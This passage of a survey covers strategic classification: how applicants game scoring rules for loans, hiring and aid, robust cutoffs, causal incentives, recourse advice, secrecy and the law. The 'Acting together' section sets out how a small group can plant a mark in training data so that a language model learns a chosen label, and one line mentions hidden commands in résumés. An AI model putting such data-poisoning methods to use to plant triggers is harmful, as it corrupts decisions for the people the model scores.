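Separate cutoffs for each group would ease the trade-off further. Zuo and Khalili mention earlier proposals to use them to address unequal costs. With cutoffs of 0.69 for group A and 0.55 for group B, both groups in the running example have a burden of about 0.55, and accuracy is 74.9%. This is more accurate than the common cutoff of 0.65, lowers the average burden and removes the gap between the groups. But institutions can seldom apply different rules to legally protected groups.

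Separate cutoffs don't necessarily remove the gap in burden. Cutoffs of 0.7 and 0.6 would approve exactly the same share of good borrowers in each group, but the burdens would be 0.57 and 0.72. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) makes the general point that equal approval rates among qualified people don't guarantee a small gap.

More recently, *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) proposes that an institution announce several possible rules and use only one, without telling applicants which. For example, a firm can say that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are good at both have little to prepare. Those who are good at only one have to work on the other to be sure of passing, and many will decide that this takes too much effort. The firm can therefore deter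 weak candidates without raising the standard for everyone.

On artificial data, a standard robust model reached 88.4% accuracy, while one with three announced rules reached 99.2% with less burden. On other artificial data, the burden first fell as the number of rules grew and then rose moderately. These results show that higher accuracy doesn't have to mean more burden when the assumptions of the 2019 theorem don't hold. But the researchers designed the first dataset to suit the method, and their simulated applicants were extremely cautious, making a change only if it would satisfy every announced rule.

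### When there aren't enough places

So far we have assumed that the lender can make as many loans as it likes. If it has money for only half of its applicants, competition among them pushes the cutoff to 0.65. Good borrowers then face burdens of 0.46 and 0.92, even though the lender has done nothing to counter gaming. The lender can't lower the cutoff to spare them because it has no more money to lend.

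Robust design can help honest applicants here. When the lender rebuilt its score from features that cost twice as much to change, the cutoff fell to 0.575, and good borrowers in both groups were better off on average after subtracting what they spent. Yet the social burden rose from 0.46 to 0.63 in group A and from 0.92 to 1.27 in group B, because it includes what refused applicants would have had to spend, which was now higher. The burden is a reasonable way to compare cutoffs when costs are fixed, but it can mislead when an institution changes the costs.

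### Disaster aid

Milli and colleagues argue for intermediate cutoffs using the example of aid organisations that use models to decide where to send help. People in need may find it very hard to change the information the model uses, so a strict cutoff can shut them out. But supplies are limited, and aid that goes to people who gamed the model is not available to others.

Suppose 600 households in need apply for emergency kits, along with 200 that are not in need but can appear to be. Requiring stricter proof would stop all 200, but it would also exclude 90 of the households in need because they could not provide it.

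| Kits available | Households in need that get one, lenient rule | Households in need that get one, strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 375 | 500 |
| 680 | 510 | 510 |
| 800 | 600 | 510 |

If there are too few kits, the organisation hands them out at random among those who qualify. The strict rule gets kits to more needy households when there are fewer than 680, and the lenient rule does when there are more. This comparison leaves out the effort that 510 of the needy households put into proving their need. It also gives every needy household equal weight, although the 90 that cannot produce proof may well include those that lost their papers along with their homes. If these households are the worst hit, the organisation has reason to stay lenient even with somewhat fewer than 680 kits.

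## Rewarding real improvement instead of blocking change

Robust cutoffs look burdensome partly because Milli and colleagues assume that nothing applicants do affects whether they repay, so all the applicants' effort is wasted. An institution can also try to make that effort useful by choosing a rule under which the easiest way to get a better score is to become better qualified.

Suppose each point applicants add to their score in the running example costs the same as before but also adds a point to their chance of repaying. The lender serves only group A and announces a cutoff of 0.7. Everyone who starts between 0.5 and 0.7 moves up to 0.7, as they did when gaming, but they now repay 70% of the time instead of 60%. The lender's accuracy is 77%, above the 75% it could reach when nobody reacted. Applicants spend the same amount as before, but borrowers repay 395 loans per thousand applicants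 instead of 375.

This example assumes that improving is no harder than gaming. Improving is usually harder, and applicants who can do either will then choose gaming unless the rule gives them a reason not to.

### Studying or cheating

A rule can sometimes make people improve even when gaming is the easier way to raise each feature. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study a person who divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees the resulting features but not the actions. If x_j is the effort spent on action j, feature i has the value

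F_i = f_i(α_1i x_1 + α_2i x_2 + …),

where α_ji is the contribution of each unit of action j to feature i, and f_i is a function that rises with effort, at a constant or diminishing rate.

Their main example is a student whose grade depends on a test and on homework. Studying helps with both, while cheating on the test and copying homework each help with only one. The table uses their numbers and assumes constant returns.

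| One hour spent on | Test points | Homework points | Gain in grade, equal weights | Gain in grade, test counts 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

When the two marks count equally, the student studies, even though cheating is the quickest way to raise either one. If the test counts for 80% of the grade, the student cheats on it. Studying is the student's best choice as long as the test counts for between a third and two-thirds of the grade.

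If cheating and copying earned 5 points an hour, no weights would make the student study. The student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 12 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when no such exchange exists, some weighted sum of the features always makes the student study. A more complex rule therefore has no advantage in steering effort, provided that better features never lower the score. The weights that steer effort well may still predict badly, and finding the most accurate rule among those that induce the right effort can be computationally hard.

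The result is purely theoretical. It assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features and that the student responds perfectly. It also assumes that the student always wants a higher score, whereas most applicants want to pass a cutoff. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who don't fully understand the rule.

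Cutoffs motivate few people, because only those just below the cutoff have a reason to move. In the example with a cutoff of 0.7, only a fifth of group A improves. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (2020) looks for rules that raise the average true quality of a whole population, such as the safety of a city's drivers. If every gain in score brings a reward, as with an insurance premium that falls gradually, the best linear rule is the one that most closely approximates true quality from the visible features. With a cutoff, the designer also has to know where people start, because even a rule that rewards the right features achieves nothing if nobody is near the cutoff. Both results assume that the designer already knows the formula for true quality.

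A badly chosen rule can also discourage behaviour that is good for people. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's concern about a tool that child welfare services use to assess risk. The tool counts a family's past use of public services, including food stamps and public housing, so families may avoid help they need for fear of being judged a danger to their children.

### Why the designer needs to know causes

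To reward improvement, an institution has to know which changes cause it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may contribute more, and past data can look the same either way. Rewarding contributions raises skill only if contributing makes people better engineers. Otherwise, applicants contribute more but their skill stays the same.

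Miller and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable. Suppose someone had a reliable method that designs a rule to improve any chosen quality, or reports that no such rule exists. The method could then reveal the direction of cause and effect between any two directly linked variables, X and Y:

1. Name Y as the quality to improve, and let people change only X.
2. If the method finds a rule that works, X causes Y.
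3. If it reports that no rule exists, Y causes X.

Repeating this for every linked pair would reveal the whole causal structure, which observational data alone generally can't reveal. The method must therefore already contain causal knowledge. The proof assumes that people can always change a cause in some way that improves its effect.

It is still possible to design good incentives, and Miller and colleagues say that their results are "not hardness results per se". An employer could find out whether open-source work improves skills by paying a random half of its junior engineers to do it and testing everyone a year later. Few institutions run such experiments, and common sense is a poor substitute. Miller and colleagues cite evidence, for example, that rewarding punctuality doesn't raise productivity, even though it sounds as if it would.

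Designing robust models also requires causal knowledge. Much of the theory, including Milli and colleagues' theorem on social burden, assumes that the more a change raises an applicant's true quality, the more it costs. Miller and colleagues show that working out these costs from data requires the same kind of causal knowledge.

An institution can keep some features that don't cause the outcome it wants to improve. A test score doesn't cause knowledge, but rewarding it makes students study if cheating is hard enough. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, a rule based only on a non-causal feature leads to improvement because people find it easier to change that feature together with a real cause than to change it alone.

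### Models that use only causes

The simplest way to apply causal knowledge is to build the model only from features that affect the outcome. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) analyses this approach for a lender who sees two kinds of features. In the paper's example, income affects repayment, while education only correlates with repayment because both depend on family background, which the lender can't see.

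Suppose borrowers repay if their income plus help from their family comes to at least $40,000 a year, and that half of all families can give $10,000 and the rest nothing. Then everyone who earns less than $30,000 defaults, and everyone who earns $40,000 or more repays. The applicants in between, 30% of the total in this example, repay only if their family can help. Suppose also that education correctly indicates 80% of the time whether a family can help.

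| | Income and education | Income only, cutoff $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reacts | 94% correct | 85% correct |
| After applicants react | 85% correct or less | 100% correct |

At first, dropping education lowers the lender's accuracy by nine points, but then applicants react. If a cheap certificate makes anyone look educated, everyone in the middle group gets one, and the first model approves them all. Under the second model, they have to raise their income to $40,000 to be approved. Once they do, they repay whether or not their families help.

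Góis and colleagues prove that a causal rule can eliminate errors in this way, and that it still works if applicants later become willing to spend even more. The theorem assumes that the hidden factor matters only within a limited range, that everyone in that range can move out of it, and that chance plays no part in the outcome. The rule works by being too demanding, so applicants with family help, who would have repaid anyway, still have to earn more to get the loan. People can get a certificate in weeks, but raising their income may take years, and until they succeed the lender has the less accurate model.

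When chance does affect outcomes, the causal model's advantage is weaker. Góis and colleagues compare models trained on data from before anyone reacted. The causal model's loss stays below a fixed limit because income keeps the same relation to repayment when people change it, while the loss of a model that uses every feature has no such limit. This difference is partly due to their measure of loss, cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes without limit, whereas the share of wrong decisions cannot exceed 100%. If applicants barely react, the model that uses every feature, including education, may well remain better.

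Góis and colleagues also find that applicants can benefit when an institution plans for their reactions, which Milli and colleagues' theory rules out. Applicants who care only about getting the loan still lose, but acceptance can also harm an applicant, since a borrower may default and lose a home, and a student may fail their college courses. Suppose a bank switches from a rule that ignores applicants' reactions to one that accounts for them. Out of 100 applicants, 10 who used to game and default now improve and repay, 5 who used to default no longer get a loan, and 1 good borrower is now denied one. Applicants also spend more in total, by the value of four loans. Together they lose the value of ten loans but avoid 15 defaults, so they gain as a group if a default harms a borrower by more than two-thirds of what the loan is worth to them.

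The experiments used simulated applicants, in some cases with features drawn from real data. No real people responded to these rules.

### Moving up by levels

Repeated decisions can make improvement more attractive, because improvement lasts while applicants have to game each decision anew. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) studies a ladder of tests, such as the steps from a first credit card to a mortgage. A good result moves a person up a level, a bad one moves them down, and an unclear one leaves them where they are. Higher levels bring larger rewards.

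Suppose one unit of improvement takes one unit of effort, and 80% of the improvement remains in the next round. The person then needs 0.8 units less effort to reach the same standard again. If they value effort saved next round at 80% of effort saved today, this saving is worth 0.64 units now, so the net effort of improving is 0.36 units. Gaming that takes 0.5 units of effort for the same gain is easier than improving in a single decision, but harder once the later saving is counted. If gaming takes less than 0.36 units, no set of levels can make people improve.

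Huang and colleagues add a "leg-up", a boost to true ability that grows with each level, as when a teacher gives more attention to students who did well on the last exam. They prove that if rewards are large enough and gaming is hard enough, some series of thresholds leads people to any chosen level by honest effort alone. Each threshold is set where the boost from that level exactly offsets the skill people lose over time. If the thresholds are lower, people can game their way to a promotion and then rely on the boost to improve. Without any boost, honest effort can take people only up to a limit. Reaching any level therefore depends on the assumption that the boost keeps growing, though in practice opportunities presumably stop growing at some point.

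The institution also has to understand people accurately. In simulations, Huang and colleagues had it design the ladder that would be best if its mistaken beliefs about people were true, then measured what happened. The table shows the most harmful errors.

| The institution's mistake | Loss in its payoff | Final share of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimates by 10% how well improvement lasts | 82% | 100% |
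| Overestimates people's patience by 10% | 33% | 28% |
| Underestimates the cost of improvement by 30% | 15% | 99% |
| Overestimates the cost of gaming by 30% | 12% | 0% |

Even a 30% mistake in the opposite direction causes a loss of less than half a percent, so a cautious design is much safer than an ambitious one. Another simulation in the paper uses real FICO credit scores as starting points, but it also relies on assumptions about how people behave.

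### Advice for people who are refused

An institution can tell refused applicants what to change instead of relying on them to work out what a rule rewards. Researchers call this algorithmic recourse. The most common method, a counterfactual explanation, finds the smallest change to an applicant's record that would reverse the decision. A lender might tell someone that they would have got the loan with two fewer credit cards.

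Advice on how to get a better decision from a model can raise the score without improving the outcome. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Since coughing is a symptom, the smallest change that gets a visitor admitted may be to take cough drops, which leaves the visitor just as infectious. If the hospital guarantees entry to anyone who follows its advice, it commits itself to admitting infectious people. Without a guarantee, visitors may follow the advice and still be turned away.

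Their alternative is to recommend the least burdensome action that is likely to improve the outcome itself, such as getting vaccinated. The hospital can keep using symptoms in its model, which would predict infection less accurately without them. But visitors who understand the model can ignore the advice and take the cough drops anyway. The hospital also has to make sure that its model's predictions reflect real improvement, which requires more causal knowledge.

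Bad advice can even stop working because many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows this with another case from software hiring. A model favours applicants who have a master's degree or who often add code on the website GitHub. Earning the degree teaches people software engineering, but free tools can produce daily GitHub activity automatically. Suppose 100 applicants have busy accounts, and 80 of them are good engineers. On the company's advice, 300 refused applicants start using such a tool, and 60 of these are good engineers. Now only 140 of the 400 people with busy accounts, or 35%, are good engineers, so when the company retrains the model, it stops favouring busy accounts. Those who followed the advice are refused again, and the 80 good engineers who were active all along lose the evidence that used to get them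 interviews.

In experiments with modelled populations, counterfactual explanations often failed in this way, and so did a more advanced method that accounts for how features affect each other but is still designed only to change the decision. Advice that targeted real improvement remained valid in a wide range of cases. König, Fokkema and their co-authors therefore recommend advising people to change only the causes of the outcome.

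But the institution has to know those causes. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) point out that the true causal model is generally unknown, and prove that without it nobody can guarantee that following the advice will work. They propose choosing actions that are very likely to succeed given what is known. A lender might then honestly tell a refused borrower that a change usually helps, and how often.

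### Who can afford to improve

Improvement can turn an unfair difference in costs into a real difference in quality. In the running example, groups A and B repay equally well, and gaming doesn't change that. Now suppose again that raising a score also raises the chance of repaying. The cutoff is 0.65, which members of A can reach from a score of 0.45 but members of B only from 0.55. The average chance of repaying then rises from 50% to 52% in group A, but only to 50.5% in group B. Anyone who later looks at the lender's records will find that group A is more creditworthy, and may not realize that unequal costs caused the difference.

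Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025), in *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, propose limiting this gap directly. An outside body, such as a regulator, decides which features people should improve, and the institution must choose a rule under which two groups put similar effort into those features. The model assumes that scores are linear, the institution knows each group's costs, and people estimate the rule from the results of others in their group.

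Limiting the gap in improvement between groups can make both groups improve less. In the earlier example, a single feature is twice as hard for group B to change. At its true weight of 1, members of A improve it by 1 and members of B by 0.5, and a lower weight reduces both changes in proportion. If the regulator allows a gap of at most 0.2, the institution has to cut the weight to 0.4. Members of A then improve by only 0.4 and members of B by 0.2, and the scores are less accurate. With several features, the institution may be able to avoid these losses by giving more weight to those that both groups can improve about equally easily.

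Efthymiou and colleagues calculated the loss of accuracy using census records, with education, occupation and type of employer as the desirable features. They grouped people by age, country or education. The limit reduced accuracy most when they grouped people by education, because those groups differed in the features the rule was meant to encourage. Fairness of effort may therefore reduce accuracy most where the groups are most unequal to begin with. The researchers made assumptions about how difficult effort is and how people respond, so the calculations don't show how much effort any real group would make.

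Some people can't improve, whatever the reward. Age and chronic illness can affect outcomes, so a model built only from causes may use them, but no incentive can change a person's age. In the income example, a borrower who lives on a fixed disability pension of $35,000 and has family help would repay, but can't reach the cutoff of $40,000. The theorem that guarantees perfect decisions excludes this borrower by assuming that everyone in the uncertain range can leave it. A lender could approve such borrowers after looking at evidence of family help, but other applicants would then have a reason to produce that evidence too.

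## Secrecy, explanations and the ethics of gaming

An institution that wants to reward improvement has to tell applicants what it rewards. Many institutions would rather not, usually arguing that people can't game a rule they have never seen. Colombia's government kept its new poverty formula secret for this reason in 2003. But applicants who don't know a rule try to work it out, and when they guess wrong, the institution's decisions can become less accurate too.

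### Guessing at a hidden rule

Hardt and colleagues warned that secrecy does not reliably prevent gaming, because information leaks and outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. In Germany, campaigners collected data from the public to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of SCHUFA, a credit bureau. Most applicants do something similar on a smaller scale by comparing their results with those of people they know.

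*Strategic Classification in the Dark* builds a model of this guessing. An institution picks a robust rule f that would work well if everyone knew it, and then keeps it secret. Each applicant sees the records of m other people and whether the institution approved them. The applicant fits a rule f̂ to these cases and makes the best response to f̂. The "price of opacity" is the accuracy the institution loses by hiding the rule:

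err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where err(f, f̂) is the share of wrong decisions when the institution uses f and applicants respond to f̂.

Even a slightly wrong guess about the cutoff can lead a lender to refuse many applicants who would have repaid. Suppose the lender in the running example serves only group A and uses the robust cutoff of 0.7, but applicants believe it is 0.69. Their guess gives the wrong decision for only 1% of the group. But everyone who would have moved up to 0.7 now stops at 0.69, so the lender refuses the fifth of the group that starts between 0.5 and 0.7, although 60% of them would have repaid.

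| What applicants believe | Accuracy with the naive cutoff (0.5) | Accuracy with the robust cutoff (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| The true cutoff | 71% | 75% |
| 0.01 too low | 75% | 71% |
| 0.01 too high | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Half too low, half too high | 73.2% | 73.0% |

Secrecy helps the naive lender here, because applicants who fall just short would mostly have defaulted, but it hurts the lender that raised its cutoff expecting good applicants to reach it. If applicants make mistakes in both directions, the robust cutoff loses its whole advantage.

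Real applicants would probably leave a margin for error. Someone who believes the cutoff is 0.69 and aims for 0.74 gets the loan, and if everyone did this the lender would lose less than a fifth of a point of accuracy. But applicants would have to move further to reach the higher target, and it would be out of reach for those who start between 0.50 and 0.54.

The paper proves that secrecy lowers the institution's accuracy whenever it changes the decision for a share of people more than twice the open rule's error rate. Everyone whose decision changes would be accepted under the open rule and is refused under the secret one. Some of those refusals are correct, but only where the open rule would have made a mistake, so they can't outnumber the open rule's errors. If the people affected number more than twice those errors, most of the refusals must be wrong. The condition is sufficient but not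 necessary. The running example doesn't meet it, and secrecy still lowers the robust lender's accuracy by four points.

The researchers also ran simulations on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, using six features that borrowers can change. When applicants had few examples to learn from, their mistakes lowered the robust model's accuracy by about 9 points. The loss was still about 4 points when each applicant had 4,096 examples, far more than any borrower has. The labels were Prosper's own risk grades, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the platform's forecast rather than with actual repayment.

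In Visy's thesis, which also used Prosper loans, the linear model did much better when applicants had to estimate the rule than when they knew it. This seems to contradict the previous result, but both fit the pattern in the table, where secrecy protects models that ignore gaming, as Visy's did, and undermines those designed to account for it.

Prosper also had a social network, which let the researchers trace what borrowers might have learned from people up to two links away. One borrower would have been approved on her true record, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her record and lost the loan. Another could have qualified with reasonable effort but knew too few people to find out. Secrecy therefore adds to the unequal knowledge discussed earlier.

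An institution that knew what applicants believe could plan for their real responses and avoid the loss. But a robust model depends on predicting those beliefs, and secrecy makes them harder to predict.

Disclosure can also be partial. FICO publishes the approximate weight of five categories, such as 35% for payment history, but keeps the formula secret. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies institutions that release true but incomplete information, and finds that this can raise accuracy even though it makes applicants better at gaming. In the running example, the lender would only need to announce that nobody who scores below 0.7 gets a loan, not how it calculates the score.

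### When disclosure leads to harmful gaming

Whether disclosing a model is dangerous depends on its features. Disclosure does harm only if a proxy is loosely tied to what should ideally decide the outcome, people can easily alter it, and their alterations lead to mistaken decisions. These three tests come from Cofone and Strandburg (2019), *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*. The table applies them to features from earlier sections, and its judgements are rough.

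| Feature | Tie to the quality | Ease of change | Wrong decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of one's own oldest account | Loose | Very hard | Few |
| A rented place on a stranger's account | None | Easy for those with the money | Many |
| Paying existing debts on time | Close | Hard to do without really paying | Few |
| A tailored cover letter, before AI | Loose | Took effort | Few |
| A tailored cover letter, with AI | Very loose | Easy | More |

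Cofone and Strandburg conclude that people can game algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure, and that blanket warnings about gaming are overblown. They are probably right that these situations are few, but gaming can be very expensive where it is possible. Medicare's public risk formula, which meets all three conditions, is an example.

The third condition is easy to overlook. In the running example, everyone who games their way past the naive cutoff of 0.5 is a bad risk, but many who game their way past 0.65 are good risks. Gaming is harmful under the first cutoff and useful under the second, so an institution can't tell from applicants' behaviour alone whether disclosure is safe.

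Some institutions may have reasons for secrecy other than gaming. Strandburg told NYU Law's *Inner Workings* of a feeling that the gaming argument was sometimes "being used as an excuse" to avoid debate about trade secrets and models that nobody can explain. *Algorithmic opacity as a principal-agent problem* proposes a test that focuses on how well the institution decides rather than on what applicants might do. It considers the kinds of errors a system makes and how its decisions fall across groups. Under this test, disclosure can be warranted even where gaming is a real concern, though someone outside the institution would need access to its data to apply it.

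*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) identifies a broad set of conditions under which a firm gains by revealing its algorithm, and in some cases its predictions even improve. This can happen when applicants who know the rule put their effort into features that make them better candidates, rather than into the unhelpful ones they might choose if they had to guess.

These analyses each describe a single decision about what to reveal. In *The algorithm game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) describe gaming as a sequence of moves and countermoves, with examples from credit scoring, employment, criminal investigation and corporate reputation. They argue that the law already encourages some moves and discourages others, without a clear policy and with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and autonomy.

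Piggybacking fits their account well, since Regulation B hindered FICO's first attempt to stop it. The rule, written for fairness to married women, had unintentionally made the score easier to game.

### Rights to an explanation

Institutions can't keep everything secret, because the law often entitles people to reasons. In the United States, Regulation B gives refused credit applicants the right to a statement of the main reasons. These must be specific and must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the official text, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) quoted in a 2023 circular.

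The CFPB has since withdrawn that circular and an earlier one on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, in a long list of cancelled guidance published on 12 May 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The circulars only interpreted the regulation, and the duty to give reasons is still in force. Amendments to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns these notices.

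One of those changes, the removal of the "effects test", does matter for gaming. The test let people challenge a lending practice that harmed a protected group even if the lender had no intent to discriminate. A higher cutoff that falls hardest on people who find gaming expensive would be such a practice, and borrowers now have less ground to object to it under this regulation.

An American adverse action notice gives limited help to an applicant who wants to game the model. Under the official commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is enough, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to be useful. Applicants learn which features hurt them, but not how the features are weighted or how far they were from the cutoff. The CFPB's circular also describes the notices as a way for consumers to "take steps to improve their credit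 status", so regulators expect applicants to respond to what they are told.

European law can require more detail. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was in fact good. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) as case C-203/22.

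The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, since most people can't understand a complex formula. The court suggested that a firm could instead say how much different personal data would have changed the result.

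Such an answer is a counterfactual explanation, but also close to a set of instructions for gaming. As with the recourse advice discussed earlier, following it may or may not make someone more likely to pay their bills.

A firm that claims a trade secret must still give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the competing interests, as Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains. But the right to an explanation is individual and applies once there is a decision to explain, so it doesn't force a lender to publish its rule in advance. One customer's explanation reveals only a small part of a complex model, though many customers who pooled their explanations could learn much more.

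### Does the AI Act cover gaming?

Neither of these rules requires an institution to prepare for applicants' responses. The most likely source of such a duty is the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants, decide on university admission or determine access to public benefits.

These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses just listed, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years without meeting the requirements.

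Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets the robustness duty as protection against unintentional problems and the cybersecurity duty as protection against deliberate attacks, but ordinary gaming fits neither category well.

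Gaming is deliberate, so it does not look like a robustness problem if robustness covers only unintentional errors. The cybersecurity clause in the European Commission's *Article 15* concerns "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. That seems a poor fit for a borrower who pays down a credit card before applying, since the borrower is authorised to apply and the record is true. Hidden commands in a résumé fit much better, because the same article lists inputs designed to make a model err. Piggybacking, in which an applicant is added to someone else's credit account to raise their own score, lies somewhere in between.

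Whether gaming counts as a fault or an attack affects how much a provider must do. Nolte and colleagues point out that systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults but only "resilient" against attacks, which suggests a slightly lower standard for attacks. They explain that a provider has more control over its own faults than over outsiders. Gaming again falls between the two, because the provider doesn't control applicants but does choose the features that reward gaming.

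Article 15 also has a clause on feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The clause covers systems that keep learning after release and produce biased outputs. It might apply to a lender that retrains its model on gamed applications, but not to one whose model stays fixed while applicants adapt. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of fixed models may still have to address feedback loops, because these can reduce the accuracy that Article 15 separately requires.

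That general duty is the best basis for an obligation to plan for gaming. If a model is 75% accurate on past data but 71% accurate once applicants know the rule, its performance is hard to call consistent. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the duty into questions for people who build hiring systems, such as whether the design allows them to check that accuracy lasts. Answering that question would require measuring accuracy on applications written after the system came into use.

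None of these laws expressly requires an institution to plan for ordinary applicants gaming its model. Article 15 arguably does so indirectly, but a court or regulator could read it more narrowly, and the technical standards that will spell out its requirements are late. The Act covers systems that infer their outputs from data and leaves out formulas that people write by hand, so Colombia's poverty score would probably fall outside it.

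Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system's output seriously affects them, even if a human made the final decision. The 2026 amendments did not change this article, so it still starts on 2 August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk start in December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on the right before then.

### Is gaming wrong?

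Apart from fraud, most gaming is legal, so whether it is acceptable is largely a moral question. The usual complaint is that gaming is unfair to other applicants, since people who have done nothing wrong can lose their places to those who game.

This complaint depends on scarcity. An applicant who games a university's admission process takes a place from another student. When a lender has enough money for every loan it wants to make, the loss falls mainly on the lender, which chose the score and can change it, so gaming the score looks more like hard bargaining.

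A second view treats gaming as self-defence against a flawed proxy. The Black activists who reworded harmless posts to get past moderation software were correcting its mistake. In *The right to game AI-systems*, van den Boom goes further and argues that gaming should count as a legitimate way to exercise agency and contest decisions in insurance, health and welfare. The paper presents this right as a thought experiment rather than a draft law, to challenge the usual view of gaming as a threat.

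Self-defence is a good argument for gaming by people whom the model would misclassify. At the robust cutoff of 0.65, an applicant with a 0.6 chance of repaying is refused unless they game, because the lender has assumed that everyone will, so it is hard to blame the applicant for doing so. The argument is weaker for the member of group A who starts at 0.46, whom the model would have correctly refused. But that applicant may also sincerely believe that the score is unfair. People are poor judges of their own creditworthiness, so a general right to game would protect both applicants.

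Cofone and Strandburg's third condition is also useful here. Gaming that moves a decision towards what a fully informed institution would have decided wrongs nobody, except perhaps by wasting effort, while gaming that moves it away needs some other excuse. But neither the applicant nor the institution knows at the time which kind it is.

### Acting together

Most theory assumes that each applicant games alone. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar, Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic, 2023) studies people who agree to change their data together to influence what a model learns. This resembles collective bargaining more than cheating. DoorDash delivery drivers tried something similar when they urged each other to decline low-paying orders to make the app offer more.

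In the simplest version, members of the group plant a signal, such as an unusual formatting mark in a résumé, and attach it to the label they want the model to learn. Let α be the group's share of the training data, and ξ the share of ordinary records that already carry the mark. A model that predicts the most common label among similar records will follow the group if

α > (1 − α)ξ,

even if all the other marked records have a different label. Suppose one ordinary résumé in a thousand has the mark. Then, among 100,000 résumés, a little over 100 participants are enough, and from then on anyone who adds the mark gets the label the group chose.

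The researchers tested such strategies on tens of thousands of résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model that predicted people's skills. Across more than 2,000 training runs, the results closely matched the theory, and very small groups gained considerable control. The groups were simulated, so the experiments did not test how hard it would be to recruit real freelancers and keep them from dropping out.

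Freelancers also supply their own skill labels, which makes this easier. A lender's labels come from repayment, so a group of borrowers could train its model to treat some mark as a sign of a good borrower only by repaying their loans. People who never intended to repay could then copy the mark.

Collective action is easier to justify morally than individual gaming when it aims for a better rule for everyone in the same position. It can also be done openly, so the institution can respond. But the same mathematics applies equally to a union and a ring of fraudsters, and when the number of places is fixed, any places the group's members gain are lost by applicants outside it.

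### Who draws the line

People who game for a living have had to think about the limits of acceptable gaming. *Rethinking Gaming* (Ziewitz, 2019) reports on fieldwork with search engine optimisers in the United Kingdom, consultants whom companies pay to make their websites appear higher in search results. Search engine companies welcome some of this work, because well-organised pages are easier to find and read, but they penalise sites for what they regard as manipulation.

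The consultants therefore distinguish "good" from "bad" optimisation, but Ziewitz found that the boundary kept shifting. They had to keep working out which side of it they were on, and to present themselves as ethical while still getting results. In Ziewitz's account, the search engine's operators create this ambiguity and leave the people they rank to cope with it, which makes being ethical a way for the operators to govern them.

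On this view, "gaming" is partly a name that the more powerful side gives to responses it dislikes. Some of those responses are still deceptive, since a bought credit history misleads a lender whatever anyone calls it. But the view is relevant to who is to blame when an institution rewards a proxy and then punishes people for meeting it.

The institution chose the proxy, usually because it was cheaper than finding out what it wanted to know, and it also decides what to check. Suppose a lender rewards borrowers for using little of their credit limit and tells a refused applicant in a notice that high card balances were the problem. If the applicant pays them off the day before reapplying, the lender has no grounds for complaint, because the applicant did what the notice implied. If the payment predicts nothing, the lender should give it less weight.

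Giving a feature less weight changes future decisions without accusing anyone, but a penalty, such as a blacklist or a cancelled contract, treats the applicant as a wrongdoer. That seems fair only if the applicant could have known beforehand that their conduct was prohibited, which is harder to show when the institution keeps its rule secret.

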